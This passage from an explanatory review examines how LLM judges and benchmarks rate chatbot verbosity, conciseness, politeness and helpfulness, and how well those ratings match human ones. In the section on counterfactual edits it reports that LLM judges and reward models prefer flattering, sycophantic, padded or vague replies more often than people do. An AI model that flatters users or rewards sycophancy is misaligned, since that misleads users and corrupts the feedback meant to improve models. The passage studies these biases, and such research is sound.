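The results suggest that brevity on trivial prompts is a poor guide to brevity on ordinary questions. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 have almost the same YapIndex (339 and 333). But of the 11 models that Majithia and colleagues tested without example answers in the prompt, Gemini had the fewest extra claims, averaging 5.4, and Haiku had the most, averaging 16.6. GPT-5.2 ranked in YapBench's top ten but averaged 14.2 extra claims, more than twice as many as Qwen3-32B, which ranked 71st. The two benchmarks used different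 prompts and settings, which may explain some of the mismatch. Haiku also had the highest average score for factual accuracy, so its length didn't come mainly from invented facts.

### Compressing the reply

ConCISE needs no reference answer. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, define an answer as concise if nobody can remove a word without harming its meaning or accuracy. To estimate how close an answer comes to this, they have an LLM write three shorter versions of it:

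- an abstractive summary, which restates the main ideas in new words
- an extractive summary, which keeps the most relevant sentences unchanged
- a pruned version, which removes every non-essential word

A second prompt then checks whether each version still has the same meaning and includes all the original names, dates and places. The score is the average share of words that remain:

ConCISE = (|AS| + |ES| + |RW|) / (3 × |A|)

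This is a simplified form of the published formula. |A| is the number of words in the answer, and the other three terms are the lengths of the abstractive summary, the extractive summary and the pruned version. If the LLM cuts a 100-word answer to 60, 70 and 50 words, the score is 180/300, or 0.60. A higher score means a more concise answer, because the LLM removed less.

The paper's own definitions contradict this. It defines |AS| as the difference in length between the answer and the summary, and the other two terms similarly. In the example, the differences are 40, 30 and 50 words, so the score would be 0.40, and padded answers would score higher than concise ones. But the paper reports that higher scores went with higher human ratings for conciseness, which makes sense only if |AS| is the length of the summary.

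The paper's rule for summaries longer than the original answer, which sets the term to zero, has the same problem. A summary of "George Orwell" could easily be longer than two words, and under the reading that fits the results, the rule would then give one of the shortest possible answers a very low score. A developer who uses the formula should instead count such a summary as 100% of the original length. The formula also has no term for a version that fails the check on meaning, so the developer has to decide how to handle one.

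ConCISE would probably rate the long refund reply from the previous section as more concise than the short one, because pruning would remove about two-thirds of the short reply but little of the long one. YapBench would give the opposite result if the minimal answer were "Yes".

### ConCISE against human ratings

Ghafari and colleagues tested the metric on WikiEval, a dataset of questions and answers from 50 Wikipedia pages. They instructed GPT-4o to write a padded version of each answer, with repetition and filler but no new facts. Three people rated answers from 1 (very verbose) to 5 (very concise) and chose the more concise answer in a set of pairs. For comparison, the researchers prompted an LLM judge to score conciseness directly from 0 to 10 and to pick the more concise of two answers.

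| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| ConCISE with GPT-4o | 0.63 | 90% |
| ConCISE with Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Mistral Large 2 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Direct LLM judge | −0.11 | 39% |

ConCISE did far better than the judge, but on an easy test. GPT-4o was prompted to make the padded answers notably longer, so a program that always chose the shorter text might have agreed with people just as often. The paper doesn't report a plain word count as a baseline, so its results don't show whether the summaries and pruning improve on counting words.

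The correlations are also less impressive than they look. The paper doesn't say how many answers were rated or what proportion were padded, but its p-values suggest about 40 to 50 answers, too few to rank the four helper models with confidence. Suppose half were padded and people always rated those as less concise. A program that could only tell padded answers from originals, and ordered the answers within each group at random, would reach a rank correlation of about 0.75. ConCISE's best correlation was 0.63, which doesn't show that the metric can detect finer differences between two ordinary replies.

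The judge's 39% is strange because guessing would give 50%. If there were about 50 pairs, one for each page, a judge that guessed would score this low about once in 13 tries, so chance could explain the result. But even 50% would be surprisingly low, since one answer in each pair was deliberately padded. A preference for longer answers, the order of the answers, or a mistake in matching labels to answers could also explain it. The paper doesn't explain the figure or mention swapping the order. The scoring comparison was also uneven, because the human raters saw the question while the judge's scoring prompt contained only the answer. One poor result from one prompt is not good evidence that LLM judges in general can't assess conciseness.

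### Necessary words and missing facts

Text that a model can remove from a response may still be necessary. A bank's chatbot may have to add a legal disclosure whenever it mentions an interest rate, but a pruning model could easily cut the disclosure. Ghafari and colleagues name regulatory disclosures and explanations in education as cases where their metric could mislead. A tutoring chatbot that answers "56" to "What is 7 × 8?" would do well on YapBench but teach the pupil very little. Factual questions can also call for an explanation. Gemini 3 Pro told a user that the largest desert in the world is Antarctica, then explained that scientists define deserts by low precipitation. YapBench counts the explanation as excess, but a user who expected the Sahara might think the answer was a mistake without it.

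Developers can fix some of these cases by hand, either by including the disclosure in the minimal answer or by telling the pruning model to keep it. Missing facts are harder to handle because neither measure detects them. ConCISE compares the reply only with itself, so a reply that omits the one thing the customer needed can still score highly if the rest is concise.

A long reply can still be incomplete. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 engineers compare LLM answers with accepted Stack Overflow answers to 363 questions about code for designing computer hardware. The engineers marked 69% of the LLM answers as verbose, compared with 6% of the human ones. Yet 49% of the LLM answers did not fully cover the main point of the accepted answer, though the accepted answer wasn't always the only good solution. The engineers still found the LLM answer more readable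 in 58% of cases. Shortening these replies would improve their score on a length measure even if they still left out the same points.

Length can also stay almost the same while the content changes a lot. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), replies written under a ban on bullet points were 89% as long as the original replies but kept only 58% of their factual claims, by GPT-4o's count. The new replies may have contained other claims instead.

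Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Say Less, Mean Better*, tested the effects of deliberately shortening chatbot replies. They told three small models to give complete answers in about 200 words, and made the models more likely to stop at the end of a sentence once a reply grew long. Replies became 48% shorter, and an LLM judge's average quality score fell only from 8.42 to 8.04 out of 10. But the share of replies in which the judge found missing information rose from 12.6% to 22.9%. The researchers also read 96 replies themselves. Their simple rule for detecting replies cut off mid-sentence agreed perfectly with their own verdicts (kappa = 1.00), but the judge agreed with them much less about missing information (kappa = 0.26) and reported omissions too often.

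## How well judges' scores match human ratings

The agreement to expect between an LLM judge and human raters depends on how much the raters agree with each other, which varies a lot for subjective qualities.

### How far people agree with each other

Two voters on MT-Bench gave the same verdict 63% of the time when ties counted. If they would agree by chance on about a third of the pairs, that is a kappa of roughly 0.45. Training doesn't guarantee close agreement either. Han and colleagues had three trained evaluators grade each of 60 LLM interpretations of teachers' remarks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than disagreement between the raters, was 0.49 to 0.55 for a single evaluator, depending on the criterion, and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average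 of three.

The same raters can agree on one question and not on another. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two researchers read 52 messages from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The messages were 13 originals, each rewritten to fit Brown and Levinson's four politeness strategies. The researchers agreed well about which strategy a message used (kappa = 0.77) but hardly agreed about whether it kept the original's meaning (kappa = 0.14), because one of them flagged far more losses of meaning than the other.

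At the other extreme, the nine people who rated GPT-2's replies from 0 to 100 for Tiwari had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is very high for ratings of overall quality. The two LLM judges had trouble ranking the same replies, which counts against one possible explanation, that the replies were easy to rank because they ranged from gibberish to correct answers.

Disagreement between people limits how well any judge can appear to do. If the random errors in two sets of scores are unrelated, the highest correlation to expect between them is:

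r_max = √(R_human × R_judge)

The reliability of a set of scores, R, ranges from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no random error. A flawless judge would be expected to correlate at only about 0.71 with a single rater whose reliability is 0.5, and at about 0.87 with the average of three such raters, which has a reliability of about 0.75. A judge that correlates at 0.6 with a single rater may therefore be doing nearly as well as possible, but a correlation of 0.1 is too low to be explained by the rater's unreliability alone.

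### Reliability without human ratings

A judge's reliability can be estimated without human ratings. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven judges on several sets of texts, including the HelpSteer2 replies. Item response theory comes from exam design, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here each reply is treated as a student and each version of the judge's prompt as an exam question. The four versions were the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms.

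The model assumes that a reply has a single underlying quality, θ, whichever version of the prompt the judge receives. The chance that the judge gives it a score of at least k is:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

β_k is the cut-off for that score, and α describes how sharply the prompt separates replies on either side of it. A reply exactly at the cut-off for a 4 has a 50% chance of getting a 4 or more. If α is 2, a reply one unit above the cut-off has an 88% chance.

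Fitting the model to a judge's scores produces an estimate of θ for each reply and a margin of uncertainty around it. Marginal reliability compares the two:

ρ = V / (V + U)

V is the variance of the estimates across the replies, and U is the average squared uncertainty of a single estimate. If V is 0.75 and U is 0.25, ρ is 0.75. This means that three-quarters of the variation reflects differences the judge consistently finds between replies, and the rest is measurement error. By convention, a ρ of 0.7 is acceptable. The researchers also calculated how much the spread of quality within each grade changed between the four prompts. A change of 0.1 or less counts as stable.

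| Judge | Reliability, helpfulness | Change between prompts, helpfulness | Reliability, verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

All seven judges reached 0.7 for verbosity, and four reached it for helpfulness. Of those four, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o also gave stable helpfulness scores when the prompt changed slightly. With the other five judges, correcting a typo in the prompt could change the helpfulness scores.

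Judges' scores can have high marginal reliability without measuring helpfulness. Choi and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.5 between the judges' scores and human ratings on their text tasks, which included summaries, dialogue and HelpSteer2.

They also compared the gap in estimated quality between replies with the top grade and replies with the bottom grade. For helpfulness, the gap was 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide for the judges as for people. For verbosity, it was 1.0 to 1.5 times as wide, so the judges used that scale more like people did. This comparison doesn't show whether judges and people gave the top grade to the same replies.

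On a set of dialogues rated for naturalness, moving from three grades to five raised marginal reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95, and seven grades brought no consistent further gain. Marginal reliability rises when a scale carries more information about the judge's own view of each reply, and a judge can consistently make fine distinctions that no person would make. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Instacart's team and Evidently AI, who prefer two labels.

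### Health advice in three Indian languages

Judges' helpfulness scores can be almost unrelated to what users think. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) collected 810 health questions from speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One person with dengue asked whether eating papaya leaves would really help. Three LLMs answered every question, and 23 native speakers rated the answers. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M (from the Indian company Sarvam AI), rated the same answers.

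For helpfulness, raters chose "Yes", "Somewhat" or "No" for whether the answer addressed the question and provided useful information. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.086 with the human ratings. Sarvam-M's had a correlation of 0.021, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both judges did best on accuracy, but the correlations were still only 0.158 and 0.113. Averaged over all four criteria, each judge's ratings had a correlation of about 0.13 with the human ratings and about 0.40 with the other judge's.

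Disagreement between the human raters can't easily explain correlations this low. Even if the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.3 and the judges' ratings 0.7, the correlation could still reach about 0.46. The judges' leniency probably contributed. Their average scores were close to the maximum, while people gave lower and much more varied ratings.

The conciseness results are harder to interpret because the study combined conciseness and completeness in a single criterion. Raters judged whether an answer gave enough detail without being too long or repetitive, so a rating of "Somewhat" could mean the answer was too short or too long. Human ratings varied more on this criterion than on any other.

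Judges that agree poorly with people on individual answers may still rank chatbots correctly, because averaging over hundreds of answers removes much of the noise. Here, average ratings from judges and people put the three chatbots in broadly the same order, with Llama 3.1 405B last. But when comparing pairs of answers, people chose Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o chose Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M, acting as a judge, chose Qwen3 most often, so it didn't simply favour its own answers.

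### Bedrock's built-in metrics

Han and colleagues tested five of Bedrock's metrics (faithfulness, correctness, coherence, harmfulness and stereotyping) on the interpretations of teachers' remarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. They didn't test helpfulness, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

Of the 60 interpretations, 59 received the top score for coherence. Gemini 2.5 Pro often stopped mid-sentence, yet it averaged 4.88 out of 5 for coherence across all 712 excerpts. This may be because the judge, according to its explanations, usually called a response logically cohesive if it contained no contradiction or obvious reasoning error. The human evaluators also rated whether the interpretation read as a clear, well-formed sentence.

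The researchers then ranked the five chatbots that had written the interpretations. A combined score from three of the metrics had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, but with only five chatbots a result that strong could easily be luck (p = 0.28). The human ratings for coherence matched Bedrock's scores for faithfulness and correctness (0.90) much better than its scores for coherence (0.36). This may also be luck, because the study calculated 20 such correlations and about one in 20 will pass the usual significance test by chance. The judge and the human raters agreed on which two chatbots were the worst, and the researchers recommend using the metrics to eliminate weak models before people compare the rest.

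The judge and the human raters disagreed widely on some individual interpretations. Someone interviewing a teacher said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and an LLM interpreted this as astonishment. People gave the interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't explicitly mentioned astonishment. For the remark "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", an LLM wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. People gave that interpretation 2.22 on average, and the judge gave it 5.

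Both errors occur because the judge relies on surface wording, so it treats a correct inference as an invention and an unsupported claim on the right topic as faithful. A helpfulness judge could make similar mistakes when a customer writes "Great, another week of waiting", since a good reply depends on recognising that the customer isn't pleased.

### Politeness and private opinions

Li and colleagues wanted a judge to label the politeness strategies in more than a thousand messages. They first tested it on the 43 Werewolf messages that both researchers had put in the same category. The judge gave the same label to 91% of them (kappa = 0.88). This agreement is excellent, but it overstates how well the judge matches people, because the test left out the nine messages that people found hard to classify. For 87% of all 52 messages, the judge chose the strategy that the rewriter had been told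 to use.

On 135 pieces of feedback from Zhao and Hawkins, the judge's accuracy fell to 70% (kappa = 0.59). It recognised all 31 examples of bald on-record feedback, which has no softening, but only 1 of the 14 off-record examples, which hint at criticism without stating it.

The judge had only the message, while the people who assigned the labels also knew the speaker's true opinion. In each scenario, someone gives a performance and asks the speaker for an opinion, and the speaker's true opinion is given on a scale from 0 to 3 hearts. "It was interesting" is a plain compliment from a speaker who gave the performance 3 hearts, but a tactful way of avoiding an insult from one who gave it 0. Li and colleagues had designed their judge to work from the message alone because a Werewolf player's private opinion isn't available in the same way.

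The human labels started as drafts by GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the hearts included in the prompt. Zhao and Hawkins then checked every label and corrected those they thought were wrong. For words that were only doubtful signs of politeness, they accepted the LLMs' choices. They acknowledge that other researchers might have labelled many cases differently, so some of the judge's errors may be reasonable alternatives.

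A judge that sees only the reply will have trouble rating its politeness whenever that depends on something outside the reply. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that "the bank details on your account seem to be out of date", the sentence might be a simple report or a polite hint to send new ones. A judge could tell the difference if its prompt included the chatbot's instructions. Without them, it will probably undercount hints.

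### What people preferred, and what they noticed

A judge's scores can also be compared with people's overall preferences, but these may be a poor measure of politeness. In Zhao and Hawkins's study, 156 people compared feedback written by humans and LLMs. They preferred the LLMs' feedback most often when the speaker's goal was to be informative (72% of the time) and least often when the scenario didn't specify a goal (58%).

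The LLMs worded their responses differently from people. People wrote "awesome" where the LLMs wrote "fabulous" or "excellent", and the LLMs kept hedging even when they were supposed to have loved the performance. In one scenario, the speaker had given a poem 2 hearts out of 3 and the goal was to be informative. The person wrote that the poem had merit and was pretty good, while the LLM wrote that it liked most of the poem but that a few places definitely had room for improvement.

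A simple classifier correctly identified whether a person or an LLM had written a reply about 83% of the time, but it picked out the preferred reply only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The preferred replies didn't differ significantly from the others in their mix of politeness strategies. The researchers suspect that many evaluators ignored the hearts and the speaker's goal and chose whichever reply sounded nicer.

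A judge could be good at predicting which reply people prefer but bad at telling apart politeness strategies such as compliments and hedges, or the reverse. A developer has to decide which ability matters for the product before collecting human ratings. Preference votes would be reasonable for choosing between two versions of a chatbot, but they wouldn't show whether customers mistake its hedged praise for criticism.

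### Repeatable scores and better judges

Tiwari tested two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's scores were more repeatable, but they were 23 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 for Qwen. A correction fitted to human labels could remove a constant excess, but it wouldn't change the order of the replies. Both judges' scores correlated most strongly with human ratings on factual questions, at 0.59 and 0.68. On writing tasks, where there is no fact to check, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.13. These are rough estimates because each category had only 60 replies.

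Norman and colleagues found two judges that were highly repeatable but strongly influenced by the order of the answers, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices were 12.5 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were only 0.2 points away, so models in the same family don't necessarily share the problem.

The study also shows how much newer judges have improved, using 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026. On MT-Bench they agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, which can't explain all of it. If chance alone produced agreement on a third of the pairs, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The percentages exclude pairs that people called a tie, but kappa appears to include them. In the original MT-Bench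 study, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of pairs when ties were included, which by the same calculation would give a kappa of about 0.49.

By the same rough calculation, agreement between people on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.45, so most of the 21 judges already match a human voter about as well as another human would. Because people themselves differ this much, more capable models may have little room to improve on MT-Bench. GPT-5.4 scored 0.457, compared with 0.451 for GPT-4o, which is nearly two years older. The gains are much larger on JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively correct answer. GPT-4o scored 0.309 on that benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.606 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875.

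A judge's labels can be consistent overall but inconsistent for the replies that matter. Li and colleagues had their politeness judge label 1,429 Werewolf messages three times each and took the majority label, which was bald on-record for 88% of them. For 81 of the 178 messages placed in one of the polite categories, the three labels didn't all match. A developer using the judge to find polite messages would have to treat nearly half of the ones it found as uncertain.

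### When nearly every reply gets top marks

Kappa can fall sharply when almost all the ratings are the same. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that gave emotional support to simulated users over many months. GPT-4o graded the conversations from 1 to 5 for memory, personalisation and emotional support. The researchers compared its grades with human ones on 30 conversations, for two versions of the same Mistral model. One version received the user's whole history, and the other looked up the most relevant earlier conversations.

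| Version | Identical grades | Average difference | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 70% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Looks up conversations | 86.7% | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Weighted kappa is ordinary kappa with partial credit for near misses. The judge and the human raters agreed more often on the second version, but kappa was much lower there. Nearly all the human grades for that version were 5, so chance could account for most of the agreement.

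An invented example shows how unstable kappa becomes when nearly all scores are the same. Suppose a person and a judge each grade 30 conversations and give only 4s and 5s. If each gives two 4s, all to different conversations, they agree on 26 of the 30, but kappa is −0.07 and the judge looks worthless. If each gives three 4s, and exactly one conversation gets a 4 from both, they still agree on 26 of the 30, but kappa rises to 0.26 and the judge looks fair.

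The human grades for the second version hardly varied, so the high share of identical grades can't show that the judge captures meaningful distinctions, although Chen and colleagues argue that it does. The low kappa doesn't show that the judge was bad either. The human grades for the first version varied more, so the result for that version is better evidence that the judge can recognise a weaker conversation.

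Correlation has a similar problem when the judge is much more lenient than people. Suppose a person rejects 30 replies out of 100 and a judge rejects only three. Even if the person also rejected all three, the correlation would be just 0.27. This may partly explain the low figures in the Indian health study, where the judges' scores were bunched near the top. The remedy is to include enough bad replies in the test, writing some deliberately if necessary, and to report how many the judge caught.

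### Errors that judges share

There is only weak evidence that a developer without human ratings can trust scores because several judges agree on them. In the health study, the two judges agreed with each other much more than either agreed with people. Tiwari found the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.53 between the judges but only 0.28 and 0.34 between each judge and the human average.

Two judges could agree better with each other than with a person even if their errors were unrelated, because a judge's ratings usually contain less random error than one person's, and random error lowers correlations. That could partly explain the results of the health study, but not Tiwari's, because the average of nine people who agreed almost perfectly contains hardly any random error. The judges in Tiwari's study must have shared some mistakes, or some standards that the people didn't hold.

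Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can achieve. If n judges each have a correlation of r with people and c with one another, the correlation between their average score and the human ratings is:

r_panel = r / √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

With the health study's figures, r = 0.13 and c = 0.40, the average of two judges' scores would have a correlation of about 0.16 with human ratings. Ten similar judges would reach 0.19, and no number of them could exceed 0.21, because averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share.

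Judges and human raters can also make the same errors, which count as successes in a study of agreement. The native speakers in the health study rated accuracy from general knowledge, by whether the information seemed trustworthy. If a fluent answer about dengue contained an error that only a doctor would notice, a judge and a rater might both approve of it.

### Whose ratings count

Each study measures a judge's agreement with a particular group of people. The MT-Bench voters were mostly graduate students, Zhao and Hawkins recruited raters in the United States and Britain, and Li and colleagues used two members of their own team. Hamna and colleagues made more effort than most to find raters who resembled the chatbot's users, and consulted five Indian health organisations about what a good answer should contain. Even so, the 15 people who wrote the questions, most of whom also rated answers,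 were all aged 19 to 36 and used chatbots regularly. Some of their questions were about caring for elderly relatives, who might have disagreed with them about which answers were clear or useful.

Averaging human ratings can hide disagreement between raters. If half of a shop's customers give a chatty reply a 5 for politeness and the other half find it overfamiliar and give it a 1, the average is 3. A judge that gives the reply a 3 matches the average exactly, even though no customer gave it a 3. If the split follows age or language, the developer can calculate agreement separately for each group and may find that the judge matches one group much better than another. Someone still has to decide whether the chatbot should write differently for each group or use one style that some customers will dislike, because agreement scores don't show which is better.

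## Experiments that change length or tone but not content

An automated judge can agree with human ratings for the wrong reason. In ordinary test data, longer replies often contain more information, so a judge that scores information and a judge that scores length will pick many of the same winners. Human ratings won't show a developer which kind of judge they have. The developer can find out by changing one feature of a reply, keeping its substance, and checking whether the verdict changes. Researchers call the edited version a counterfactual because it shows the reply as it would have been if only that feature were different.

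Suppose a judge compares these two invented replies about a late refund:

> We sent your refund on Monday, and it should arrive by Friday.

> We can confirm that we sent your refund to you on Monday, and you should now expect it to arrive with you by Friday.

The second reply has twice as many words and the same two facts. If a judge of helpfulness chose the padded version in most of several hundred such pairs, regardless of which version it saw first, the padding would be the likely cause. A judge of conciseness should almost always choose the shorter version. In most of the experiments below, the judge is asked only which reply is better overall, so it is debatable whether a changed verdict is an error.

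Researchers have focused mostly on length since 2023, when Keita Saito and colleagues found that LLM judges favored longer answers more than people did.

### Edits that change too much

Even the refund replies differ slightly in content, since "We can confirm" suggests that somebody checked. Researchers need hundreds of pairs, so they usually have an LLM write the edits, which can change the content more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates padding with a sentence on the benefits of exercise, but the longer version adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. A judge that prefers it might be rewarding the extra information rather than the length.

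Removing a feature seems to be harder than adding one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade the quality of edits from 1 to 10. Simple rewrites averaged 9.38 when they added a feature but 7.97 when they removed one. A more guided method raised the average for removals to 9.32. These grades come from an LLM too, so they are only a rough check.

Tone is particularly difficult to separate from content because people often soften criticism by weakening it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) used an LLM to rewrite comments from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, making the comments more receptive to the other person's view. A second LLM checked that each rewrite still blamed the same person about as strongly, and it counted a softened verdict as unchanged. That rule is sensible, but a reader told that they were "perhaps a little unfair" receives a different message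 from one told that they were wrong.

Tone also affects length, because an apology adds words. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) therefore controls length when selecting the 500 pairs for each of its other tests, which include flattery and emotional tone.

### Flattery, Fluff, and Fog

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features:

- length
- structure, such as lists instead of prose
- jargon
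- sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them
- vagueness, which means many general claims instead of a few specific ones

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Most of the questions for vagueness were about research on language technology, where a good answer has to be specific.

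GPT-4o answered every question and then rewrote its answer twice. In the length test, the first instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, and the second was to make the result shorter again. The judge compared the two rewrites without seeing the original. An LLM tends to make other changes when it rewrites a text, such as smoothing the grammar, so comparing the original with a rewrite would mix the effects of those changes with the effect of length. Comparing two rewrites removes much of this problem because both have been through the same LLM.

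Three people compared each pair, and the majority view became the human verdict. The researchers rated the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise. The study compared the human verdicts with those of four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). A reward model learns from people's past choices to give each reply a single score, and developers use it mainly in training.

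The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the version with jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. The models' nearly even split on jargon was far from people's view, even though it could look neutral, because people disliked jargon. The models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often.

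The LLM judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. They also chose vague answers more often than people did. The reward models chose flattering replies slightly less often than people, so a result for one kind of evaluator may not apply to the other.

These comparisons are more reliable for overall rates than for single pairs, because the human raters often disagreed. The published agreement rates imply that, excluding ties and three-way splits, all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs, when random choices between two responses would produce unanimity 25% of the time. They agreed on about 57% of the vagueness pairs. When a model disagrees with the human verdict on a single length or flattery pair, that is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong.

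Two of the edits also changed the substance. For vagueness, GPT-4o was instructed to cover more aspects of the topic without giving enough detail, so those pairs test whether a judge detects a loss of content. For sycophancy, it was instructed to validate the user's perspective. That could turn a balanced answer to the question about modern art into one that agrees modern art is lazy, so the judges' preference for flattery may partly be a preference for agreement.

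The reward models' training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one of the two replies was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn such a pattern and apply it more strongly than people do. On the edited pairs, a feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, across the five features.

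The proposed fix is to use the same kind of edit to create extra training data. The researchers took past comparisons in which neither reply had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the reply people had rejected. They then trained the reward model to prefer the reply people had chosen. They needed only 500 to 1,000 such examples for each feature.

The share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with the human majority, averaged over the five features, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness (down 22.8 percentage points) and jargon (down 17.1). The drop for length was 3.4 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so it could be due to chance. Disagreement rose slightly for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether a model picks the better reply, hardly changed.

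The rise for sycophancy is hard to interpret. The reward models already chose flattering replies less often than people did, and the training widened the gap. That is an error if the aim is to match people, but a developer who doesn't want a flattering chatbot might prefer it. The fix also requires a model the developer can retrain, which rules out most commercial LLM judges.

### Padded answers and cut-off answers

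A judge's preference for long answers could be a preference for complete ones. To separate the two, Soumik (2026) gave five judges two kinds of answer pairs in *Judging the Judges*. In 50 pairs, an LLM had expanded a short answer from an average of 64 words to 178 by elaborating without adding facts. Another 25 pairs matched a full answer of about 485 words with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that rewards only length would prefer the longer text in both sets, while one that rewards content should prefer it only in the second.

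The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1. If there are no ties, a score of +0.44 means the longer answer won 72% of the time.

| Judge | Padding, plain prompt | Padding, with step-by-step reasoning | Chose the complete answer over the cut one, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
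| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

All five judges could recognise a complete answer, but three also rewarded padding. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards brevity and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Claude's score amounts to a difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance unless it called most pairs ties. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to explain by chance.

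The results depended on the prompt as well as the model. When Soumik prompted the judges to reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's score rose to +0.26 and Claude no longer favoured shorter answers. The same prompt raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58% to 65%, so a developer who chose a prompt by its agreement with people could end up with a judge that rates padded answers more favourably.

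In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik first scored the verdicts by position, then rescored them all by which text was actually longer, keeping these 16 pairs. The correction changed the results substantially.

Formatting affected four of the judges nearly as much as padding did, or more. When the same content was presented in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type), their preference scores for the markdown were +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o's was +0.10. Two people, one of them Soumik, chose the markdown version 57% of the time on 30 of the pairs, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, people favored structured answers about as much as the models did. Soumik's human figure is less certain than theirs because it comes from only two raters,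 who agreed on just 53% of the pairs.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones behave differently. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They used 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one of which was clearer and more coherent. Earlier tests had padded only the worse answer. They padded each answer in turn, because where the padding goes determines which kind of bias the test can detect:

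| | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge likes padding | May choose the wrong answer | Still chooses the right answer |
| Judge dislikes padding | Still chooses the right answer | May choose the wrong answer |

All five of the 2026 judges were biased against padding. Padding the better answer changed each judge's verdict on at least five more pairs per 100 than giving it the same prompt twice did. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo still favored padding. A test that padded only the worse answer would have missed the newer judges' bias or counted it as accuracy.

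It is debatable whether this new tendency to mark down padding is a fault. The judges didn't follow the prompt's instruction to ignore length. But padding also makes an answer less clear, and the better answers were better mainly because they were clearer. The tendency will mostly help developers who want concise replies. It could do harm where a long answer is necessary and the judge mistakes detail for padding, which these pairs don't test.

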